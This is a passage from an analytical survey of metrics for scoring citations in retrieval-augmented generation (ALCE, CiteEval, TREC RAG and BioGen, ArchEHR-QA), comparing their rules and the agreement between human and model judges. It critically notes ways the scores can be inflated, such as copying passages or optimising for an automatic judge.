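| GPT-4, five passages | 68.5 / 75.6 | 25.9 / 27.0 | 44.0 / 50.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, five passages | 62.9 / 61.3 | 15.1 / 15.6 | 38.3 / 37.9 |
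| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 26.7 / 26.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 15.5 |

On ELI5, about half of the sentences written by ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support from their citations. Weak search results probably explain part of this. The top five passages covered only 9.6% of the points that Gao and colleagues extracted from reference answers, yet ChatGPT's answers covered 12.0%. Some of that content must have come from the model's memory, and no citation to those five passages could have supported it.

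ALCE's citation recall gives a sentence 0 both when the model had a supporting passage but didn't cite it and when no passage supports the sentence. A developer would need to fix the citations in the first case and the answer or the search in the second.

To test the automatic scores, Gao and colleagues had people judge a sample of answers from ASQA and ELI5. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. When ALCE labelled a sentence's citations insufficient, people agreed 84.2% of the time. When it labelled a citation irrelevant, they agreed only 66.1% of the time.

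ALCE's scores also agreed less with human judgments when they were used to choose the answers. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and a program kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. On the ASQA sample, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% according to ALCE, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to human judges. Nearly half of the gain ALCE measured came from selecting answers that the entailment model scored too highly.

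In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found much worse agreement on LongBench-Cite, their set of 1,000 questions and summarisation tasks on long English and Chinese documents, in which models cite numbered sentences. When they applied ALCE's method to 150 answers from the most varied part of the set, kappa fell to 0.247 for recall and 0.146 for precision. With GPT-4o as the judge and their own rules, kappa was 0.593 for recall and 0.655 for precision.

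The comparison is somewhat unfair to ALCE. The human annotators followed the same rules as GPT-4o, under which a citation counts as relevant if it supports any key point of the statement. TRUE was also trained on English data, which probably hurt its performance on the Chinese material. Even so, the 2023 agreement figures don't hold for every kind of document.

### Partial support and all-or-nothing recall

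Like the FEVER score, ALCE's recall gives no partial credit. A statement whose citations establish nine-tenths of it gets 0 for both recall and precision, the same as one whose citations establish none of it.

The score also depends on how the answer is divided into sentences. Suppose an answer gives the date of the coup attempt and calls Kinshasa the capital in one sentence, citing only document 4. Its recall is 0. If the answer instead has one sentence about the capital, with no citation, and another about the coup attempt in Kinshasa, citing document 4, its recall is 50%, even though the information and evidence are the same. Liu and colleagues also scored whole sentences, explaining that no clear linguistic definition of a single claim was available.

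TRUE also checks each sentence on its own, without the context that Rashkin and colleagues filled in for their annotators. It may therefore have to test whether a passage entails "It establishes the concept of inertia" without being given what "it" refers to.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their precision rule overlooks partial support. In their example, a statement has three citations, where one passage contains part of the statement and the other two together contain all of it. The rule labels the partial passage irrelevant, although they think it should not lose credit. They preferred the audit's rule but had no model that could reliably recognise partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to do it, but the results were poor.

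Stronger judges soon made graded scores practical. LongBench-Cite, for instance, gives a partially supported statement a recall of 0.5, and its precision rule doesn't require the statement to be fully supported. An answer to the coup question that cites only document 4 would get a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 1, whereas ALCE gives 0 for both.

### Redundant sources

Gao and colleagues did not intend to penalize redundant citations. They note that writers often cite several sources to add credibility, and that readers may welcome this for medical advice. But their rule allows redundancy only when each source supports the whole claim alone. If two documents each give both the capital and the date, both count. If the answer instead cites documents 2 and 4 along with document 5, which also identifies Kinshasa as the capital, document 2 is irrelevant under the rule, because it is not enough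 alone and documents 4 and 5 suffice without it. Document 5 is irrelevant by the same reasoning. Only document 4 counts, although the reader also needs document 2 or document 5.

In an extreme case, a well-supported sentence can get a recall of 1 but a precision of 0. Suppose a sentence gives a film's director, year and country, and cites three passages. One passage gives the director and year, another the year and country, and the third the director and country. No passage supports the whole sentence alone, but any two together do, so all three are irrelevant by ALCE's definition.

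Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, changed the definition to avoid this. They count a citation as relevant if it supports the statement alone, or if adding it to some insufficient group of the other citations makes the evidence sufficient. If extra text never undoes support, this is the same as requiring the citation to belong to at least one minimal evidence set among the cited documents.

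The table applies the three precision rules to the coup claim. Documents 7 and 8 each contain both facts, and annotators are assumed to accept document 2 as partial support:

| Documents cited | Recall | Audit precision | ALCE precision | Redefined precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0/1 | 0/1 | 0/1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 1 | 3/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
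| 2, 4, 7 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| 7, 8 | 1 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |

All three rules penalise the irrelevant document 3. They differ only when the sources overlap, but that difference has changed a ranking. Qian and colleagues tested seven models on ASQA with passages chosen to contain the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked fifth under ALCE's rule, with a precision of 51.9%. It ranked first under the redefined rule, with 67.6%, just ahead of Llama 3 8B at 67.5%. Its precision on ELI5 rose from 24.9% to 47.2% under the redefined rule. Neither rule is clearly right, since some readers want a short list of sources and others want a full one, and Qian and colleagues report both scores.

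Qian and colleagues' change to recall is harder to defend. ALCE gives 0 to every statement without a citation, including harmless ones such as "Next, I will answer the question from the following aspects". Qian and colleagues therefore leave an uncited statement out of the average if the supplied passages, taken together, do not entail it. This exempts transitional remarks and common knowledge, but a model could also add a false sentence that no passage supports, leave it uncited and lose nothing on recall.

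Other variants also report precision but define it differently. In *Cite Pretrain* (2025, appendix), a citation is correct only if a single chunk of the cited document entails the claim. Documents 2 and 4 would both fail for the coup claim, but such cases are less common because a program first breaks answers into smaller claims. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses citation scores as a reward for training a research system. Its judge decides whether all the evidence cited for a claim, joined together, is relevant, so an irrelevant source can go unnoticed among relevant ones. Precision figures computed under different rules are therefore not comparable, even on the same questions.

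### Copying a passage

The easiest way to get a high citation score is to avoid writing anything. Gao and colleagues tested two "systems" on ASQA that copy from the top search result and cite it:

| System (ASQA, 2023) | Citation recall | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 73.6 | 40.4 | 66.6 |
| Copy the whole top passage | 99.4 | 35.1 | 20.8 |
| Copy its first two sentences | 98.7 | 18.9 | 67.2 |

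Both copying systems get nearly perfect citation scores because a passage entails itself. ALCE therefore also scores correctness and fluency. On ASQA, correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response. ALCE measures fluency with MAUVE, which scores how closely machine-written text resembles human writing overall.

These extra scores catch both shortcuts, but only narrowly when a system copies the whole passage. That shortcut scores only about five points below ChatGPT on correctness, so detecting it depends mostly on MAUVE, the fluency score. Gao and colleagues attribute its low MAUVE score to the passages being longer than the human answers, which average 65 words. They also warn that MAUVE is sensitive to length and style, and they use it mainly as a sanity check. A system that copied about 65 well-chosen words might do better on both measures, although they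 didn't test one. Without the correctness score, readers can't use an ALCE citation score to tell a careful answer from copied text.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ALCE. For example, *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses ALCE to test citations to passages, and LongBench-Cite to test citations to smaller spans of text. The best scores have risen, mostly through training aimed at citations.

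In *FineRef*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write an answer, label the errors in its citations and then correct them. It reached a citation F1 of 84.9 on ASQA in February 2026. A version built on Llama 2 7B got 68.4 on the harder ELI5 questions. They compare these results with GPT-4's scores of 71.9 on ASQA and 46.9 on ELI5, but those match the scores from 2023, so the comparison doesn't show how FineRef compares with current frontier models.

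Some of this progress may also come from optimizing for the scorer. The training reward in *FineRef* includes a citation F1 computed by another automatic consistency model, and the ChatGPT experiment above showed how selecting for an automatic score can inflate it. To assign error labels, the consistency model compares each cited passage separately with the whole sentence and counts a low score as a mismatch. If a sentence needs two passages, both may be labeled as mismatches, which would teach the trained model to prefer sentences that a single passage can support.

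On LongBench-Cite, Zhang and colleagues reported an average citation F1 of 65.6 for GPT-4o and 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. LongCite-8B, a much smaller model that they trained on examples with citations, got 72.0. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, raised this to 79.1 in February 2025 with a training signal that needs no labels. It scores the cited sentences *E* for a statement *s* in a document *D* as:

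log *p*(*s* | *E*) − log *p*(*s* | *D* without *E*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model would write the statement *s* given that text. The score is high if the model would still write *s* from the cited sentences alone and would be much less likely to write it without them. These two conditions are versions of sufficiency and necessity, but they describe the model's behaviour rather than what a reader could verify. If the model has memorised a fact, or the document repeats it elsewhere, deleting a good citation may barely change the probability.

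The highest average that Chuang and colleagues measured was 81.3, for Anthropic's Citations feature running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several documents, the feature had a precision of 94.1 and a recall of 61.9. Nearly everything it cited was relevant, but the citations often did not support the whole statement.

### CiteEval's objection

The changes so far keep ALCE's basic idea that good citations entail the statement. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality and raises three main objections to it.

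One limitation is that the scorer doesn't compare the cited source with the others that the model retrieved. Suppose an answer explains inertia and cites the script of a science-fiction film, although the search also returned a physics book. If the script states the idea correctly, the citation gets full marks. A citation that supports only half of a statement scores zero, even if it is the best source available. Detecting either case would require giving the scorer everything that the model retrieved.

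They also object that some sentences shouldn't have citations. A sentence may restate the question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences in the answer, such as the number of calories in an Oreo without its filling. ALCE marks such sentences as failures when they have no citation. A score of 0 or 1 is also too crude to distinguish between a missing essential source, a slightly redundant one and a misleading one.

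Xu and colleagues built a benchmark called CiteBench around these objections. Annotators read 1,200 answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models, along with all the retrieved passages. For each sentence they did the following:

1. They decided where the content came from. For 87.0% of sentences it was the retrieved passages. The rest came from the question, from earlier sentences or from the model's memory, and annotators did not rate their citations.
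2. They edited the citations, giving a reason for each change. They could delete a citation as misleading, redundant or inferior to another source, or add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weaker source or increase credibility.
3. They rated the original citations from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (excellent).

They gave the top rating to 62.0% of the sentences and the lowest to 10.3%. The most common correction was adding missing evidence, which made up 11.3% of all edits (counting a citation left alone as an edit). Removing redundant citations made up 4.5%.

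An automatic version, CiteEval-Auto, has GPT-4o follow the same steps. It combines GPT-4o's own rating with a rating computed from the edits. A regression on 200 human-rated answers estimated how much each kind of edit should lower the computed rating. An edit that adds a missing source lowers it more than one that deletes a surplus source.

Xu and colleagues then compared automatic scores with the human ratings of individual sentences. A correlation of 1 would be perfect:

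| Automatic score | Correlation, all rated sentences | Correlation, cited sentences only |
|---|---|---|
| Recall as in ALCE, judged by TRUE | 0.409 | 0.227 |
| Recall as in LongBench-Cite, judged by GPT-4o | 0.607 | 0.329 |
| CiteEval-Auto, using GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.469 |

CiteEval-Auto is the best of the three in both columns, though its new definition of quality explains only part of its lead over ALCE. LongBench-Cite's recall still measures whether the cited text supports the statement, but it uses a stronger judge, allows half credit and exempts sentences that need no citation. Those changes alone close about three-fifths of the gap.

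The cited-only column excludes sentences with no citation, which are easy to mark down and account for some of the agreement. Without them, CiteEval-Auto falls to 0.469, close to the 0.459 of a simpler method in which GPT-4 Turbo judges separately whether each citation supports the sentence. CiteEval-Auto has a clearer lead when whole answers are compared (0.502 against 0.196).

The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. LongCite-8B beat GPT-4o on LongBench-Cite by 72.0 to 65.6. On CiteBench, GPT-4o scored 0.898 out of 1 under CiteEval-Auto, and LongCite-8B scored 0.559. LongCite-8B left 45% of its sentences on CiteBench without citations, and Xu and colleagues suspect that LongBench-Cite is too generous to such answers because it gives full marks to every sentence that needs no citation. The two benchmarks also used different documents, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole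 reversal.

There is a good case for keeping the simpler entailment test. The human raters in CiteBench followed guidelines that covered redundancy and credibility, and CiteEval-Auto's prompt contains nearly the same guidelines. Its high correlation with their ratings therefore shows that GPT-4o can apply the guidelines, not that they define a good citation correctly. The entailment test is also cheaper to run, and anyone can download TRUE and reproduce an old score, whereas a commercial model may change or disappear.

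The ratings also do not always distinguish too little evidence from too much. Under CiteBench's guidelines, a 4 can mean that one potentially relevant citation is missing or that one slightly unnecessary citation is present. A missing citation may leave a reader unable to verify the sentence, while an unnecessary one may only take a little extra time to check. ALCE's recall is crude, and TRUE sometimes makes errors, but a score of 0 has the definite meaning that the cited passages, taken together, did not establish the sentence.

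## TREC: graded support and the cost of human judgement

Unlike ALCE, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) has people read the cited passages and lets them label support as partial. TREC is an annual evaluation of search systems, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran for the 34th time in 2025. The organisers set several tasks, called tracks. Research teams submit their systems' outputs, called runs, and NIST's trained assessors judge the runs.

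*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how the RAG track, which began in 2024, scores citations. The questions came from recent Bing searches that call for a long answer, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Systems answered from a collection of 113.5 million web passages, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. They had to divide each answer into sentences and could cite up to 20 passages per sentence.

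### Half credit for partial support

The assessor reads a sentence and a cited passage, then chooses one of three labels:

- Full support (weight 1): the passage supports all of the information in the sentence.
- Partial support (weight 0.5): the passage supports some of the information but not all of it.
- No support (weight 0): the passage does not support any part of the sentence.

A sentence with no citation automatically counts as having no support. Weighted precision is the total weight divided by the number of judged citations. Weighted recall is the same total divided by the number of sentences in the answer. Thakur and colleagues give an example with three sentences:

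| Sentence | Citation | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passage 1 | Partial support | 0.5 |
| 2 | Passage 2 | Full support | 1 |
| 3 | None | No support | 0 |

The total weight is 1.5. Dividing it by the two citations gives a weighted precision of 0.75, and dividing it by the three sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.5. Under ALCE's rules, the first sentence would score 0, so precision would be 0.5 and recall 0.33.

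Half credit distinguishes a citation that supports part of a sentence from one that supports none of it, but the average doesn't show how support is distributed across an answer. Weighted recall is 0.5 if every sentence has partial support, and also if half of the sentences have full support and the rest have none. A reader can fully verify half of the sentences in the second case but none in the first.

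### One passage per sentence

With a fixed budget, the organisers could judge all the citations for a few questions or one citation per sentence for more questions. They chose more questions, so the judges read only the first passage that each sentence cited. If sentences had three citations on average, judging them all would have reduced the number of questions covered from 36 to about 12 for the same number of judgements.

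That is a reasonable choice for comparing systems, since a ranking based on 12 questions could easily change with another 12. However, it makes the scores much less informative about whether the cited evidence is sufficient. Here is the coup claim again, which needs document 2 for the capital and document 4 for the date. Document 3 is irrelevant, document 7 contains both facts, and the assessor is assumed to label document 4 "partial support":

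| Documents cited, in order | Label of the first | TREC weight | Sufficient together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Partial | 0.5 | no |
| 4, 2 | Partial | 0.5 | yes |
| 4, 3 | Partial | 0.5 | no |
| 3, 4, 2 | None | 0 | yes |
| 7 | Full | 1 | yes |
| 7, 3 | Full | 1 | yes |

Two documents that together prove a claim score 0.5, the same as one document that proves part of it. A complete set of evidence scores 0 if an irrelevant document is placed first.

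One answer to the Taylor Swift question said that the 11-year age gap with John Mayer, along with his reputation as a playboy, strained the relationship and left her feeling taken advantage of. The first cited passage mentioned the age gap and the reputation, and both the human judge and GPT-4o labelled it "partial support". Another passage in the collection reports that the age gap strained the relationship and that she felt taken advantage of. Together the two passages support nearly all of the sentence, but adding the second citation would not have raised the system's score.

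Judging every citation separately would not solve this, because documents 2 and 4 might each get "partial support" and still average 0.5. The assessor would have to judge them together, as annotators did in Liu, Zhang and Liang's audit of search engines. TREC modelled its precision and recall on that audit but left out the joint judgement. Thakur and colleagues leave scoring several citations per sentence to future work.

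The rule also changes what precision measures. A system can add 19 irrelevant passages after a good first one without lowering its score, although Thakur and colleagues describe precision as a penalty for citing too much. Within one answer, weighted recall equals weighted precision multiplied by the share of sentences that have a citation, so the two differ only when some sentences have no citation.

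According to NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* page, the released support judgements cover one citation per sentence. Testing joint support on these answers would therefore require new human labels.

### Comparing the assessors with GPT-4o

TREC also tested whether a model could do the assessors' job. GPT-4o labeled the same sentences and passages with the same three labels, using a prompt that suggested the "according to" test. The comparison covered about 11,000 sentence-passage pairs from 45 runs on 36 questions. The assessors worked from scratch on 22 of the questions, and on the other 14 they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

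| Condition | Judge | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | Human | 41% | 25% | 35% |
| From scratch (6,742 pairs) | GPT-4o | 46% | 36% | 18% |
| Editing GPT-4o's label (4,165 pairs) | Human | 44% | 26% | 31% |
| Editing GPT-4o's label (4,165 pairs) | GPT-4o | 49% | 32% | 19% |

When the assessors worked from scratch, they chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of pairs. Two judges who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on about 34%, so Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. In the largest disagreement that Thakur and colleagues single out, 15.1% of all pairs, GPT-4o chose "partial support" and the assessor chose "no support".

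When the assessors edited GPT-4o's labels instead of labelling from scratch, agreement rose from 56% to 72%. The assessors had seen GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and could leave it in place if they were unsure, so the 72% doesn't measure independent agreement. Thakur and colleagues suggest that assessors tended to agree with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake. The data fit this explanation, because the most extreme disagreement, where GPT-4o chose "full" and the assessor chose "none", stayed about as common (6.3% of pairs, against 5.9% from scratch). The two conditions also used different questions, which could explain part of the increase. The 72% figure is useful for planning work in which people correct a model's labels, but 56% is the better estimate of how often GPT-4o and the assessors agree independently.

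The judges agreed much more about which systems were better. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two rankings order pairs of systems, was above 0.79 for both scores in both conditions, so the judges ordered about nine pairs in ten the same way. Rankings can agree this well despite the low agreement on labels because many errors average out, and a judge that is equally lenient to every system doesn't change the order.

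The scores themselves still depend on the judge, as three of the 2024 runs show for the from-scratch questions. Each cell gives weighted precision, then weighted recall:

| Run (2024) | Human judges | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| Top run by human precision, from the group IITD-IRL | 0.793 / 0.793 | 0.868 / 0.868 |
| Organisers' baseline with GPT-4o | 0.654 / 0.401 | 0.741 / 0.467 |
| Organisers' baseline with Command R+ | 0.642 / 0.583 | 0.778 / 0.718 |

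The human judges scored the GPT-4o baseline slightly higher than Command R+ on precision, but the GPT-4o judge scored Command R+ higher. Both the human judges and the GPT-4o judge scored Command R+ clearly higher on recall, because the GPT-4o baseline left roughly four in ten sentences without a citation.

Missing judgements may also have distorted the rankings. A run called webis-manual got a precision of 0.70 from GPT-4o but less than 0.15 from the human judges. However, its answers average about 14 sentences in GPT-4o's results and fewer than two in the human ones. The human judges probably never judged most of its answers, and the unjudged answers seem to have counted as zeros.

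All of these figures concern a single passage at a time, so a high tau can't show that GPT-4o recognises when several passages are sufficient together. Thakur and colleagues tried giving it several cited passages at once, and their impression was that it did better with one.

### Disputes about partial support

In at least three-quarters of the disagreements in the from-scratch condition, one judge chose "partial support". That label is the hardest to apply consistently because it covers everything from a passage that lacks one small detail to one that confirms only a name.

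To find out who was right, Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 pairs on which the assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. A new human judge labelled them from scratch, as did another model, Llama 3.1 405B:

| New judge | Condition | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | From scratch | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Human | Editing | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | From scratch | 0.60 | −0.20 |
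| Llama 3.1 405B | Editing | 0.46 | −0.06 |

On the from-scratch pairs, the new human judge matched GPT-4o 51% of the time and the original assessor 31% of the time. On the edited pairs, the figures were 52% and 37%. Random choice among three labels would match either one about a third of the time, so the judge's agreement with the original assessors was close to chance.

This is weaker evidence than Thakur and colleagues suggest for their claim that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative for judging support. It rests on one extra person, who still rejected GPT-4o's label almost half the time. The sample also leaves out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o agreed, so it can't measure how often either is right overall. Llama and GPT-4o agreed closely, but that doesn't show their labels are right, because two models can share a bias. Both labelled about half the sample "partial support",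 whereas the assessors labelled 47% "no support" and the new human judge labelled 50% "full support".

The two kinds of judge also made different mistakes. GPT-4o sometimes treated similar terms as equivalent, such as "police" and "security specialists". It could overlook information at the end of a sentence, which led it to choose "full support" too often. It also chose "partial support" when a passage shared the theme of a sentence but confirmed none of it, which gave the citation half credit instead of none.

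The assessors' main mistake was overlooking evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. For example, one sentence stated that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor chose "no support". Assessors also occasionally chose "full support" when the passage contained no evidence, perhaps because they already knew the fact. The rules forbid using outside knowledge, but this is hard to prevent when the questions are about celebrities.

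Even the corrected labels are debatable. One sentence was about "some partners" who had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's naivety, but the quoted part of the passage described only one partner. Thakur and colleagues count the assessor's "full support" as correct and GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake, but a strict reader could reasonably agree with GPT-4o.

### The 2025 and 2026 editions

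The 2025 track made the questions harder but kept the shortcut. Teams received 105 requests, each several sentences long, and answered each in up to 400 words (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). One asked about athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business in sport, and about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. Answers to such requests often draw on several documents, so it matters more whether the cited documents together support what the answer says.

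The judges again read only the first citation for each sentence. In its guidelines, the TREC RAG Track (2025) told teams to list citations from strongest to weakest, so a good system should at least not lose credit by putting an irrelevant passage first. But the sample answer in the guidelines has two or three citations for every sentence, and the judges would have ignored more than half of them.

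NIST's assessors scored support on 17 requests, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, served as the automatic judge. The table gives weighted recall for three runs, along with the share of essential facts that the answers fully covered (measured by the assessors on 22 requests):

| Run (2025) | Support, human | Support, GPT-OSS | Essential facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 6% |
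| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 19% |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 39% |

The run with the best-supported sentences covered the fewest essential facts of the 20 runs that the assessors checked for coverage, and the run that covered the most had weak support. The best-supported run's name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that its team used no language model, perhaps copying sentences from the passages instead. If so, the team used the same shortcut that gave two copying systems nearly perfect citation scores on ALCE. Some runs did badly on both measures, so the trade-off isn't universal.

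GPT-OSS gave nearly every run a higher score than the assessors did. Upadhyay and colleagues report a high Kendall's tau between the two rankings and call the model a reliable surrogate for comparing runs, though they found more disagreement on individual requests. A single run's rank could still change considerably. The run lg_nt_q4d12l3_c scored 0.48 with the assessors and 0.79 with GPT-OSS, and rose from 17th place to sixth.

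Teams can also optimise for an automatic judge. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports on a team that filtered its citations with a method resembling the official automatic judge of another TREC 2025 track, RAGTIME. Filtering raised the team's citation support in RAGTIME from 0.83 to 0.99. In the RAG track, where people judged the citations, its runs had a weighted precision of 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks set different tasks, so the gap does not show exactly how much filtering inflated the score, but the researchers describe the 0.99 as partly circular.

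Some 2026 results are out, but the two participants' papers from November contain no official scores for citation support. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report how much of the expected content their answers covered and which answers people preferred, but neither measure can replace a citation score. In the team's own tests, separate checks of citation support found weaknesses that automatic comparisons of whole answers had missed.

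*DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes the new rules. An answer can have up to 1,024 words, and each sentence can have up to three citations, with the strongest first. A sentence without a citation still gets a recall of 0.

Their development scores show that a system can improve precision without giving readers more evidence. They had GPT-4.1 mini check every citation, deleted those it labelled "no support", and kept those with partial support. By their estimate, weighted precision rose from 0.725 to 0.926, while weighted recall stayed at 0.731. In the answers they submitted, 24.3% of sentences had no citation.

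### BioGen: scoring contradictions separately

In the RAG track, a passage that contradicts a sentence gets a weight of 0, the same as an irrelevant passage. TREC's biomedical track, BioGen, distinguishes the two, because a reader who follows a medical citation needs to know whether the study found the opposite. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition made finding contradicting evidence a main objective, where before it had been a secondary feature.

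Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues describe two tasks in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*. In the first, a system receives a sentence from a medical answer, along with some existing references. It must find up to three new PubMed abstracts that support the sentence and up to three that contradict it. Experts assign each abstract one of five labels: supporting, partially supporting, contradicting, neutral or irrelevant.

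Support and contradiction then get separate scores. Strict scoring counts only fully supporting abstracts as support, while relaxed scoring also gives full credit for partial support. The experts could not judge every abstract that systems found, so recall is lenient. A system gets 1 for a sentence if it finds at least one correct abstract, and 0 otherwise.

Systems were much better at finding supporting abstracts than contradicting ones. The highest relaxed precision for supporting abstracts was 68.3%. For contradicting abstracts, the organisers' baseline scored highest, with 8.3% precision and 10% recall. These figures are rough because the experts judged only 244 abstracts on 10 topics, but automatic scoring of all the runs showed the same weakness.

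In BioGen's second task, the system writes an answer of up to 250 words with up to three citations per sentence. The experts' labels produce three scores:

- Citation coverage is the share of sentences with at least one supporting citation.
- Citation support rate is the share of citations that support their sentence.
- Citation contradict rate is the share of citations that contradict their sentence.

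Suppose a sentence cites one study that supports it and one that contradicts it. Under BioGen's metrics, its coverage is 1 and its support and contradict rates are both 50%. The RAG track would score the sentence 1 or 0, depending on which study is cited first. BioGen's scores reflect more of the evidence, but they still rely on separate judgements of each citation.

Contradicting citations were uncommon in the 2025 answers, at 1% to 7% of citations in the runs that experts fully assessed. A second evaluation used Llama 3.3 as the judge. Each cell gives the experts' score, then the model's:

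| Run (2025) | Coverage | Support rate | Contradict rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam_bergen_llama-70b | 87.6 / 98.8 | 79.0 / 98.2 | 2.0 / 0.7 |
| hltbio-gpt5.searcher | 74.7 / 97.0 | 70.0 / 94.5 | 5.1 / 0.9 |
| hltbio-lg.searcher | 66.3 / 93.5 | 63.8 / 94.1 | 6.5 / 0.5 |

Gupta and colleagues see broad alignment between the two evaluations and leave a detailed comparison to future work. But for these three runs, the model's scores are far more favourable. The experts rated hltbio-lg.searcher more than 20 points below the Amsterdam run on coverage, while Llama 3.3's scores for the two were about five points apart. Llama 3.3 also marked the fewest contradictions in the run where the experts marked the most.

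## Patient records: scoring essential and supplementary sentences

BioGen's systems cite medical research, but patients who have just left hospital often have questions that only their own records can answer. ArchEHR-QA (EHR stands for electronic health record) tests whether a model can answer such questions from hospital notes and cite the right sentences. Every sentence a system could cite already has a gold label, so the benchmark, unlike TREC, doesn't need assessors to judge the citations afterwards.

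Sarvesh Soni and Dina Demner-Fushman of the US National Library of Medicine built the dataset. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes 134 cases. The current release, *ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), on the data-sharing site PhysioNet, has 167. Each case contains a patient's question, a clinician's short version of it, an excerpt from a hospital note with numbered sentences, and a clinician's answer of about 75 words.

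The questions come from a public health forum and the notes from MIMIC, a pair of databases of anonymised hospital records, so the person asking is never the patient in the record. Because no public dataset links patients' messages to their own records, Soni and Demner-Fushman searched for notes that fitted each question and adjusted small details of the question to match. A note may therefore not answer everything the person asked.

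Each sentence in the excerpt has one of three labels:

- Essential: the answer must cite it.
- Supplementary: the answer may cite it as extra support.
- Not relevant: the answer should not cite it.

The average excerpt has 25.7 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. Soni, a clinical informaticist, and Demner-Fushman, a doctor and computational linguist, assigned the labels. Licensed clinicians then revised them and wrote the answers, and Demner-Fushman reviewed the result.

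### Strict and lenient scores

ArchEHR-QA pools all the sentences an answer cites and compares them with the labels. The strict score counts only essential sentences as correct, while the lenient score also counts supplementary ones. The lenient score includes supplementary sentences in recall as well as precision, so an answer loses lenient recall for omitting one, even though the label makes it optional.

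Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering*, give an example. A patient with sludge in the bile duct asks why doctors advised ERCP, a procedure that reaches the duct with a scope passed through the mouth, when medication might have flushed the sludge out. The excerpt has eight sentences, paraphrased here:

| Sentence | Content | Label |
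|---|---|---|
| 1 | During ERCP, doctors placed a stent (a small tube) to drain a duct blocked by stones and sludge | Essential |
| 2 | They removed no stones, because the patient's blood was clotting too slowly | Supplementary |
| 3 | Pus drained from the duct, and doctors advised at least a week of an intravenous antibiotic | Not relevant |
| 4 | Doctors stopped another antibiotic | Not relevant |
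| 5 | The patient returned for a second ERCP because liver test results were still getting worse | Essential |
| 6 | Sludge and stones had blocked the stent | Essential |
| 7 | Doctors cut open the end of the duct and removed several stones and the stent | Essential |
| 8 | A final scan of the duct found nothing abnormal | Supplementary |

The overview includes a sample system answer that cites sentences 1, 3, 7 and 8. Two of its four citations are essential, and it cites two of the four essential sentences, so strict precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. For the lenient score, sentence 8 also counts, which makes precision 3/4. Recall is 3/6, because there are now six sentences to find, and F1 is 0.6. The table compares this answer with some other possible sets of citations:

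| Sentences cited | Strict precision / recall | Strict F1 | Lenient precision / recall | Lenient F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 8 (sample answer) | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 (clinician's answer) | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2, 8 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.33 | 0.50 |
| All eight | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 / 1.00 | 0.86 |

The lenient score gives odd results here. Citing the whole excerpt scores higher than the clinician's own citations, and citing only the two optional sentences gets half marks.

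Without sentences 5 and 6, a reader of the sample answer can't tell that the first ERCP failed to solve the problem. The liver tests kept getting worse and the stent became blocked, so doctors needed a second procedure to remove the stones. The sample answer reads as if one ERCP had placed the stent and cleared the duct.

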